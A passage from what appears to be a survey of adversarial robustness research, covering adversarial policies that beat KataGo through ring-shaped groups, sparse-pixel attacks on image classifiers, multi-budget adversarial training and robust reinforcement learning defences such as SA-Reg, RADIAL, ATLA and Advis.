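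The attack was weaker in human-shaped sumo, where a player who falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of bouts, less often than normal opponents did. The attack did much worse with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the victim seeing 15 numbers for its opponent's joints instead of 24, which gives the adversary less to manipulate. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

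Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A runner that practised only against the adversary forgot how to play against a normal blocker. One that practised against both lost to the normal blocker 57% of the time, about ten percentage points more than before. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had originally. They won by lying on the ground to trip the runner rather than by confusing it.

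These victims played worse than people would, so they may have lost because they were weak players. Testing this explanation requires a victim that is clearly skilled.

### Training an adversary against KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a group with no liberties left is captured.

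KataGo, which learned by playing against itself, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. Visits per move measure the amount of search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than 128 visits per move.

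They gave the attacker gray-box access, which means that it could run KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights. Training worked as follows:

1. Start the adversary's network from random weights.
2. Play games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and learn only from the adversary's own moves, since the aim is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When the adversary searches ahead, use its own network for its own moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.
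4. Start with an early, weak version of KataGo. Once the adversary wins often enough, move on to a later version, and after the last version give KataGo more and more search.

The first adversary trained for 20 GPU days (days of work on one NVIDIA V100 graphics card), or 0.13% of KataGo's own training. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass. KataGo estimated its lead at about 135 points, but under the computer scoring rules, a few stray enemy stones kept KataGo's large territory from counting. The attack depends on these rules and stops working once KataGo does a little search. Wang and colleagues blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

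They repeated the attack on the patched program. The second adversary took 2,223 GPU days, at most 14% of KataGo's training, and found a weakness that had nothing to do with passing. It also worked on the unpatched program:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

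The last row covers only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 83%. Search clearly helps KataGo, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, which is too slow for most uses.

This adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang and colleagues were looking for this kind of circular relationship. Simpler scripts that played random moves, followed the edge of the board or mirrored KataGo's moves had little success once KataGo used four visits or more.

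### Why a ring of stones confuses the network

The adversary first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones form a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

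David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours. A simple way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own to a running total and pass the total to the next stone. This works for a line of stones, but in a ring the total returns to where it started and goes round again, so three liberties can be counted as six and a group in danger looks safe.

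Counting correctly would require the network to keep track of which stones it had already counted. Wu argued that training gave it little incentive to learn this, because large rings that are not already safe probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. He was more than 70% confident in the general idea. As evidence, he reported that editing the position to break the ring corrects KataGo's misjudgement, even when the inner group stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, one with a ring and one without, and found that the network's activity differed sharply in a few channels of one layer.

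### People and other programs

One of the paper's authors, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot on a public server and beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits per move. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. A mid-level amateur also reported a successful attempt, according to the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*.

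The trained adversary transferred less well. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. These rates are low partly because its search still predicted KataGo's replies when it played other programs. They are still remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs, since even the best professionals almost never beat these programs. People have since used the ring strategy by hand against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and two further programs, FineArt and Sai. Because a person can adapt the strategy to a new opponent, human play better shows how widespread the weakness is.

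### Three defences and the adversaries that followed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings already on the board. The attackers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that by May 2023 the new network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games, even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the improved networks for about half as long again as its original training. It won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

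Wu had expected the fix to be incomplete. He wrote in the forum thread that an early retrained network had improved mostly in positions close to the final capture, and that the improvement would need several more rounds of training to reach earlier moves. An attacker could therefore set up the capture well in advance.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The second defence alternated between training the victim and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the new victim. The third replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant points on the board. They trained new adversaries against each defence.

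| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's training as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
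| Ring positions, May 2024 network | ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Arms race | ring, last adversary in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Arms race | ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Arms race | ring, separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which is new, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could take one back. The rules forbid that recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. More search by KataGo largely stops the attack.

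Each victim in the arms race learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, usually more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. The next adversary changed the size of the ring, its location or the shape of the group inside. A person would see these as minor variations and find the correct reply about equally easy in all of them, but learning to counter one did little to prepare the network for the next. The defence also weakened the network's ordinary play, since the final victim lost 66% of its games to the undefended network it had started from.

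It did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, but its progress stalled at 4,096 visits, where it won only 4%. The original adversary, by contrast, had quickly gone from beating KataGo at low search to beating it at high search.

The transformer result weakens the simplest form of Wu's explanation, that the trouble comes from passing counts between neighbours. The transformer doesn't have to work that way, yet the original adversary won 2.5% of games against it with no retraining. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore these positions. That fits the other half of Wu's account, the shortage of examples. The 467% in the table is high because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU days and most of the adversary's total came from its earlier training against KataGo.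 Adapting it to the transformer took about 409 GPU days.

### KataGo in 2026

Since those tests, KataGo's developers announced on the project page in August 2026 that self-play was moving to transformer networks, and the program's strongest rated network is now a transformer. The announcements include no results against ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was much weaker and trained separately, so its failure doesn't show that the new networks are vulnerable, but it is a good reason not to assume that the new design fixes the problem.

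The Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo in 2017, thinks the strongest programs can still be beaten. The Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a livestream in which he recommended playing like a fool. By his account, researchers set very weak programs against strong ones, and people then found they could copy the method, making chaotic moves that the program follows until it collapses. He said it works even after giving the program nine stones. The only evidence here is his remark, and the report names the program as AlphaGo without specifying a version.

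A match the month before shows how different this is from beating a program by playing well. 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. In the second game, he chose an opening that reduced the space left to fight over, then protected his lead. Shin needed a two-stone handicap to win by sound play, whereas Pelrine could give a KataGo bot nine stones and win with a trick. The programs and time limits differed, so one can't simply add the two handicaps, but those differences don't easily explain such a large gap.

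### Does it matter if such positions are rare?

One reply is that these positions almost never come up. Wu notes that a notable case appears in top professional play only every few years and usually makes the Go news. This is a good answer for someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games. If a dangerous ring appeared in one game in a thousand and KataGo lost every such game, its overall win rate would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point.

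The same arithmetic explains why the weakness stayed hidden. No measure of average strength would have revealed a loss of that size, and years of use by professionals and enthusiasts didn't reveal it either. Rings are rare only when the opponent isn't trying to make one. An opponent who knows the trick can produce one in almost every game, so the 97.3% figure applies to that opponent instead of the 0.1%.

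Another objection in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* is that the attacker had an unfair advantage. Someone who could query a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times might find winning lines against him too, and it is debatable whether that would count as beating him. The adversary did play about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo, and a human champion would change his approach after a few strange losses. But people usually deploy such programs with fixed weights, so the programs can't adapt between games. Pelrine also needed no such access to beat Leela Zero.

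Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, asked to take over without hindsight, would consistently do much better. None of the defended programs meets this standard, even though KataGo's average play was far above human level. An amateur shown the decisive position would capture the small inner group almost every time, so KataGo's worst play was below amateur level.

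It is less certain how far this applies beyond Go. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues consider Go a favourable case for defenders, because the attacker has few legal moves, the programs are far stronger than people, and training already consists of playing against an opponent. Both could be right. The programs in these experiments learned mainly by self-play, so the results are stronger evidence about that way of training than about skilled agents in general. Methods that train a varied population of opponents may do better.

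*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) applies the idea of attacking through legal moves to models that learn chess by predicting the next move in a written game. One of its attackers tries each legal move and picks the one after which the model assigns the highest probability to any single illegal reply. This attacker looks only one move ahead, so it is more like FGSM than the adversary that beat KataGo.

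In a cooperative game, an adversary can ruin the shared score just by doing nothing, which reveals no weakness in its partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) rules out such sabotage by requiring the adversary to play in a way that would make sense with some partner. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare meals together, an agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with such an adversary.

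## Defences and the attacks each one stops

The retrained Go programs beat the adversaries they had practised against but lost to new ones. Similarly, adversarial training, the most common defence for image classifiers and agents under observation attack, protects them mainly against the kind of change they were trained on.

### A minimum of a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make a network's average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has altered each of the $N$ training images as harmfully as the budget allows:

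$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\delta_i \in S} L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

For each batch of images, training runs an attack to find harmful changes within the allowed set $S$, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

The formula leaves out changes outside $S$, so training does not target them and can even make them more harmful. Compare two linear models that classify clean images equally well. One uses 100 grey pixels with a weight of 0.01 each, and the other uses a single pixel with a weight of 0.5. If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.03, the output shifts by 0.03 in the first model and 0.015 in the second, so training against this attack favours the second model. But an attacker who changes one pixel from black to white shifts the output by 0.01 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

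Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses the strongest perturbation its attack finds. If the attack is weak, the network may learn to resist it but stay vulnerable to other perturbations within the same budget.

### Twenty pixels against models trained on other changes

Zhong and Liu measured how well different kinds of training carry over to sparse changes. They let sparse-AutoAttack, their ensemble of three few-pixel attacks, change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in each CIFAR-10 image.

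| Changes used in training | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞, up to 8/255 per value | 87.4% | 5.3% |
| ℓ2, length up to 0.5 | 95.2% | 10.2% |
| ℓ1, total up to 12 | 80.7% | 16.9% |
| Sparse, found by PGD with projection | 77.5% | 2.4% |
| Sparse, found by Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| Sparse, found by Sparse-PGD (sTRADES) | 89.8% | 61.7% |

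The ℓ∞ model in the second row is robust by the usual standard. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists its accuracy as 58.5% when every colour value may change by up to 8/255. The ranking also includes the three other ℓ∞-trained models that Zhong and Liu tested. The four models' accuracy ranges from 55.5% to 67.7% under ℓ∞ attack, but only from 5.3% to 6.7% with 20 changed pixels. The model with the lowest ℓ∞ accuracy has the highest accuracy against pixel changes, so in this small group, better protection against faint changes did not bring better protection against sparse ones.

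The training limits help explain the order of the rows. Flipping one pixel from black to white far exceeds the ℓ∞ limit and is more than three times the ℓ2 limit. The same flip has an ℓ1 size of 3, so an attacker with the ℓ1 limit of 12 can flip four pixels, and the ℓ1 model's training included changes of this kind. But flipping 20 pixels can produce an ℓ1 change of up to 60, five times the training limit.

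The same obstacle limits the theoretical results in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026). The paper extends its results from ℓ2 budgets to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ budgets by rescaling the limit, because a limit on one of these norms also limits the others. It can give no such guarantee for a limit on the number of changed pixels, because one pixel with no limit on its value can, in the worst case, move an image far enough to cause a large error.

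### Training on sparse changes

To train sTRADES, Zhong and Liu ran Sparse-PGD for 20 steps on every batch, with a larger pixel budget than in the test. They combined it with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network when its predictions for the clean and altered images differ. The sAT model uses the same attack but trains on the altered images alone.

The choice of training attack matters as much as the budget. The model trained with projected PGD keeps 56.0% accuracy against that attack but only 2.4% against the ensemble. Sparse-RS is strong with thousands of queries, but with only 20 it is too weak to be useful in training.

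Running twenty attack steps per batch takes a lot of computation, so the usual shortcut is to train with one. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) finds that this fails when the attack can change only a limited number of pixels, mainly because a single step picks the wrong pixels rather than the wrong colours. Starting from a random perturbation helps one-step training against attacks with other kinds of limits, but it does not solve the problem here.

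The 61.7% in the last row is probably too high. Zhong and Liu also attacked an sTRADES model with the same clean accuracy, apparently the same network, and reduced its robust accuracy to 46.7% with two patches of 3 × 3 pixels. These patches cover at most 18 pixels, so an attacker with a budget of 20 could have made the same changes. If the network is the same, sparse-AutoAttack missed a successful change on at least 15% of the images. Its gradient-based attacks were especially weak against this model, leaving an accuracy of at least 81.7%, while Sparse-RS left 61.8%. That gap is a sign of gradient masking. Even 46.7% is far higher than the robust accuracy of any of the models trained under other budgets.

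Protection also depends on how the changed pixels are arranged. A single 5 × 5 patch reduced the accuracy of sTRADES to 26.7%, while a model trained on such patches had 55.9% accuracy under the attack. On larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, sAT had 61.2% accuracy with 200 changed pixels, while an undefended network had 0%. A 14 × 14 patch (196 pixels) reduced sAT's accuracy to 14.6%.

These tests don't establish how a sparse-trained model fares under an ℓ∞ attack. The nearest evidence comes from models trained on ℓ1 changes, and it is mixed. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) found that such a model kept 53.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, compared with 71.0% for a model trained on those changes. On MNIST, with a much larger ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, an ℓ1-trained model had no robust accuracy when the attacker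 could choose among ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes. A model that must withstand both faint and sparse changes therefore needs testing, and probably training, against both.

### Why one budget can work against another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that a model sometimes cannot withstand two kinds of change at once. In their setting, the label is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong value and many weak ones. For example, the strong value could equal the label 90% of the time, while each of 10,000 weak values has a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Each weak value is then mostly noise, but their sum has the same sign as the label about 98% of the time.

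An ℓ∞ attacker who can change every value by up to 0.04 can make all the weak values lean toward the wrong label, but hardly affects the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker whose changes can total up to 2 can reverse the strong value, but would need a total of 400 to reverse the weak ones as well.

After the ℓ∞ attack, an input with the label +1 has a strong value that usually indicates +1 and weak values that lean toward −1. An input with the label −1 has the same distribution after the ℓ1 attack. Any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other, so a classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than guessing.

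The proof applies to this artificial data, where every useful feature is easy for one of the attackers to reverse. Real images may have features that resist both, so Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on several kinds of change and measured how much accuracy the networks lost.

### Training against several budgets

Two ways of combining attacks in training have been tried. For each training image, the "max" strategy runs an attack under every perturbation budget and trains on the most harmful result, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of the results. With both strategies, the compute needed for training grows in proportion to the number of budgets.

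On CIFAR-10, the attacker could choose the more damaging of an ℓ∞ change and an ℓ1 change for each image. Robust accuracy was 16.4% for a model trained on ℓ∞ changes alone, 53.1% for one trained on ℓ1 changes alone, and 59.4% and 61.1% for models trained on both with "avg" and "max" respectively. If training on both had not reduced robustness, a single model could have reached 66.2%, the score of the ℓ1-trained model against ℓ1 attacks. Covering both therefore lowered robust accuracy by about five percentage points, far less than the theory allows in the worst case.

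The result on MNIST was much worse. A model trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks seemed robust to gradient-based attacks, but its accuracy fell to about 50% under attacks that don't use gradients. Its first layer had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, so a small ℓ∞ change leaves them below the threshold and has no effect. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so a gradient-based attack can't detect that this would help. The training loss fell because the attacks used in training missed these harmful changes.

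An attacker can also do more damage by combining two attacks than by choosing between them. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation and shift of the image with a smaller ℓ∞ change, the accuracy of a model trained on both fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes had less effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Later methods try to reduce the drawbacks of covering several budgets. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) introduced one of the standard baselines, multi steepest descent, which compares the budgets at each step of the attack instead of after separate attacks finish. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty to adversarial training that makes a network's weights less correlated, and reports state-of-the-art accuracy against the worst of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks when combined with an earlier multi-budget method by Jiang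 and Singh. None of these three budgets directly limits how many pixels change, so this result doesn't imply protection against attacks that change a few pixels by any amount.

Union robustness scores are comparable only if they use the same definition of "union". *Generalist++* (2025) averages the scores under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. A model that scores 50% under one and 70% under the other gets 60% by this definition, but an attacker who can choose between them leaves it with at most 50%.

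The conflict also persists as the number of attacks grows. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from a CIFAR-10 model that already resisted ℓ∞ changes and measured how training on each of 21 attacks affected robustness to the others. The overall effect was a net loss of 0.355. Training on ℓp changes improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which alter the content or appearance of an image in more natural ways, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to ℓp changes. The order and mix of attacks can therefore matter as well as the number.

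### Keeping an agent's actions stable

Most training methods for robust agents either add a robustness term, weighted by $\kappa$, to the ordinary loss or change the experience that the agent learns from. The methods below all defend against observation attacks within a fixed budget, and none of them prepares an agent for an opponent who makes strange but legal moves.

SA-Reg, from Zhang and colleagues' work on altered observations, penalises an agent if a small change to the observation can change its choice of action:

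$$L_{\text{SA-Reg}} = \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big).$$

As before, $B(s)$ contains the observations the attacker may show the agent in state $s$, and $D$ measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ. Suppose a robot draws the force on a joint from a bell curve with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.10. If $D$ is the KL divergence, an attack that shifts the mean to 0.32 adds 0.02 to the loss, and one that shifts it to 0.50 adds 2.

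SA-Reg's penalty follows from the theorem that an attacker who can barely change the action probabilities can barely lower the return. But SA-Reg penalizes a harmless change of action on open ground as much as one that sends the robot over an edge. An agent could also reduce the penalty to zero by ignoring its observations, so the penalty's weight $\kappa$ can't be too large.

### Worst-case bounds

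SA-Reg needs a search for the worst observation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces RADIAL, which instead calculates limits on the action values that any allowed observation could produce. It does this by passing a range of values through the network instead of a single value. If a unit computes $2x_1 - 3x_2$ and each input can vary by 0.1 in either direction, its output can vary by 0.5 in either direction. Repeating this for each layer gives a lower limit $\underline{Q}$ and an upper limit $\overline{Q}$ for the value of every action. The true values always lie between these limits, but the limits can be much too wide in a deep network because they allow combinations of values that no single input could produce.

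For a DQN agent that took action $a$, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_y d_y \max\big(0,\; \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_y\big), \qquad d_y = \max\big(0,\, Q(s,a) - Q(s,y)\big).$$

The sum covers all actions $y$. The loss is positive when a worse action's range overlaps the chosen action's range or comes too close to it. The factor $d_y$ gives an overlap more weight when the two actions differ greatly in value.

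The Pong agent described earlier assigns values of 0.9 to up, 0.6 to staying put and 0.5 to down. If an attacker can shift each value by up to 0.2, up could be worth as little as 0.7 and staying put as much as 0.8. Staying put then adds 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.7 + 0.15) = 0.075 to the loss, and down adds 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.7 + 0.2) = 0.08. If training narrows each range to 0.05 on either side, up is worth at least 0.85 and the other actions at most 0.65, so the loss is zero.

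For agents trained with PPO, RADIAL assumes that an attack makes every good action as unlikely, and every bad action as likely, as the limits allow, then minimises the resulting loss. Oikarinen and colleagues report that RADIAL agents took between a half and a tenth of the computation to train that Zhang and colleagues' agents did, and withstood larger perturbations. Like SA-Reg, RADIAL protects each decision separately and does not estimate what an attacker could achieve over an episode.

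### Practising against a learned adversary

ATLA, short for alternating training with a learned adversary, is the closest counterpart to adversarial training for images. It seeks

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu J(\pi, \nu),$$

where $J$ is the agent's expected return when adversary $\nu$ alters its observations. Training holds the agent fixed while the adversary learns to lower its return, then holds the adversary fixed while the agent learns to recover, and repeats. The agent's loss is the ordinary PPO loss. Only its experience changes, because it now comes from episodes under attack.

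SA-ATLA uses the SA-RL adversary and PA-ATLA uses PA-AD, so both account for long-term harm. But both require a second agent and extra experience, and the victim may learn to resist only the adversaries it trained against, as happened in the Go arms race.

### Estimating the worst return without an adversary

Suppose a robot can reach its goal along a cliff for a return of 10, or by a longer inland road for 8. An attacker who causes one wrong step reduces the return to 2 on the cliff and 7 on the road. Ordinary training teaches the robot to take the cliff route, and making its actions more stable there would not by itself lead it to choose the road.

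WocaR-RL trains an additional network, $\underline{Q}$, to estimate the return under attack. As Andam and colleagues describe it, the network's target after reward $r$ and next state $s'$ is

$$r + \gamma \min_{\hat a \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s', \hat a),$$

where $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains the actions that an attacker could cause in $s'$. The calculation has the same form as an ordinary Q-value target, but assumes that the attacker chooses the next action. With accurate estimates, it would rate the cliff at 2 and the road at 7.

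The agent then trains with a PPO loss that uses these worst-case values in place of the usual measure of how good an action was. A second term applies SA-Reg, weighting each state by the agent's normal expected return minus the worst value of any action there. Training therefore pushes the agent hardest to keep its actions stable in states where a mistake would lower its return the most. Andam and colleagues found that the existing WocaR-RL program leaves out these weights, so its results don't test the full method.

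Andam and colleagues' own method, Advis (2026), needs neither an adversary nor an additional value network. It reuses episodes from ordinary training and calculates what the average return would have been if an attacker had shifted the agent's action probabilities. It gives each episode the weight

$$\rho = \prod_t \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

In this technique, called importance sampling, each fraction divides the recorded action's worst-case probability by its probability when the agent took it. The worst-case probability comes from the same kind of bounds that RADIAL uses.

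Suppose an agent makes a single decision, going forward with probability 0.9 for a return of 10, or sideways with probability 0.1 for a return of 2. In 100 normal episodes, 90 forward and 10 sideways, the average return is 9.2. If an attack would change the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the return under attack can be calculated from the same episodes by weighting each forward episode by 0.6/0.9 and each sideways episode by 0.4/0.1. The weighted average is (90 × 0.667 × 10 + 10 × 4 × 2)/100, or 6.8, which is the true average return under attack.

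Training can then maximise the estimated return under attack, or penalise the difference between that estimate and the normal return. No version of the loss worked best on every robot. An episode's weight is the product of the ratios at each step, so it can become very small. If each of 100 steps has a ratio of two thirds, the weight is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the episode contributes almost nothing to the estimate. Advis therefore uses short sections of episodes and lower-variance forms of importance sampling, and raises the perturbation budget gradually.

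Andam and colleagues implemented all these methods in one library and timed them on the simulated HalfCheetah robot. The table gives training time relative to ordinary PPO.

| Method | What it adds to training | Accounts for later steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | penalty for changes in action | no | 1.9 |
| RADIAL | loss under worst-case limits | no | 2.0 |
| SA-ATLA | adversary that alters every value | yes | 2.1 |
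| PA-ATLA | adversary that chooses an action | yes | 3.9 |
| WocaR-RL | network for worst-case values | yes | 2.1 |
| Advis | reweighted normal episodes | yes | 1.4 |

The Advis figure is from a version with a batch size close to the others'. RADIAL is no faster than SA-Reg here, probably because this version of SA-Reg computes limits in a similar way. Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three robots in the main comparison, but it gave up some normal performance. On Hopper, for example, its return without an attack was 2,600, compared with 3,555 for SA-Reg.

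### When the training attack leaves nothing to learn

A strong attack can make a task impossible. If a robot's only route runs along a cliff and the attacker can hide the edge completely, no amount of training will get the robot across, and it may learn to stay where it is. A weak attack avoids this, but the robot learns little from it on open ground. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the strength of the attack to the situation.

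Let $Q^*$ be the best return that any policy could achieve after an action without an attack, $Q^*_{\text{worst}}$ the best under the strongest allowed attack, and $Q^*_\xi$ the best under attack $\xi$. The attack preserves a share $\alpha$ of the reward if

$$Q^*_\xi(s,a) \ge Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\big(Q^*(s,a) - Q^*_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

In the example with two routes, $\alpha = 0.6$ means the attacker must let the agent achieve a return of at least 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 on the cliff and 7 + 0.6 × 1 = 7.6 on the road. If the attacker reduces the returns to exactly these limits, the road is the better choice. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the limits are 8.4 and 7.8, so the cliff is better again. $\alpha$ therefore controls how much normal performance the agent should give up for safety, as well as whether it can still learn.

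Nobody knows these best returns for a complex task, so Schott and colleagues train a network to predict the return for different sizes of perturbation. They use a slowly updated copy of the agent in place of the best policy. At each step, the program tries 40 sizes and finds the largest one that should preserve enough reward. It then picks the size it uses at random, usually below that value. Occasionally it picks a larger one so that the network keeps learning about strong attacks.

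The experiments started from a trained HalfCheetah agent and continued its training under attack for 30 million steps. Agents trained with a fixed perturbation size did well mainly at that size. Drawing the size at random gave broader protection, but the agent trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ earned a higher return than these agents at every size tested and also without an attack. The main results come from one robot and three training runs per setting, and the experiments cover only observation attacks. The results support adapting the attack to the state, but they do not yet show that one value of $\alpha$ would suit other tasks.

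### Detecting and repairing observations

Retraining an agent to resist attacks can make it perform worse when nobody is attacking it. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022), Xiong, Eappen and colleagues leave the agent unchanged and put two networks, a detector and a denoiser, in front of it. The detector learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations. If its reproduction of the latest observation differs too much from the one received, it flags the observation, and the denoiser gives the agent a repaired version.

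The denoiser has to train on altered observations. Xiong and colleagues create them by attacking a recording of normal behaviour, so training doesn't require a robot to fall. The repaired observations let many agents perform well despite attackers who didn't know about the defence. Under a learned adversary, the defence raised the return of a Walker2d agent from 187 to 4,772. The agent was trained with TD3, a method that produces policies that always choose the same action for a given observation. Across ten agents, the defence preserved 91% to 100% of the return without an attack.

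Xiong and colleagues describe the results as comparable to ATLA's, with a higher worst-case return for five of the ten agents. But four of those five were TD3 agents, while ATLA trains its agents with PPO. Of the five PPO agents, only the one for Hopper had a higher worst-case return than ATLA's.

They also tested attackers who knew about the defence and tried to fool the detector and the agent together. The agents' return under these attacks ranged from 28% lower to 63% higher than under the ordinary attacks. Where the return was higher, the informed attacker did worse than the uninformed one, even though it could have used the ordinary attack. Those results show that the search for attacks was poor and are not evidence that the agents were safe.

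Xiong and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to randomness in the two networks, which they consider an advantage. Croce and colleagues exclude image defences with random outputs from their ranking because such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. This kind of detector also relies on attacks looking unusual, but a perfect illusory attack produces the same distribution of observations as normal play.

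### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no change within a given budget can alter a network's decision on a particular input. The limits behind RADIAL can provide one. For example, if the Pong agent's value for "up" is always at least 0.85 within the budget and no other action's value can exceed 0.65, the agent will move up whatever the attacker does within that budget. A failed attack doesn't prove this, because a better attack of the same kind might succeed.

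A failed certificate does not prove that an attack exists, because the limits may be too wide. Certified accuracy, the share of test images with a proof, is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Tramèr and Boneh note that certified accuracy is much lower than the accuracy adversarial training achieves in tests, and they expect the gap to widen when a defence must handle several kinds of change. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defence" because a proof for known inputs does not cover new ones.

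A proof at one step covers only the agent's decision at that step. If 99% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode have a certificate, an attacker may still have ten chances to change the action. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate the possible damage by finding every action that the limits don't rule out at each step and making the agent take the one it rates lowest. This requires running the episode only once, but the lowest-rated action is not always the most harmful in the long run, so the resulting return is not a guaranteed minimum.

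## Testing a defence against a range of adversaries

The same network can look robust or vulnerable depending on the attack used to test it. Zhong and Liu's network trained against PGD₀, the version of PGD that limits how many pixels can change, has 56.0% robust accuracy against that attack but only 2.4% against sparse-AutoAttack.

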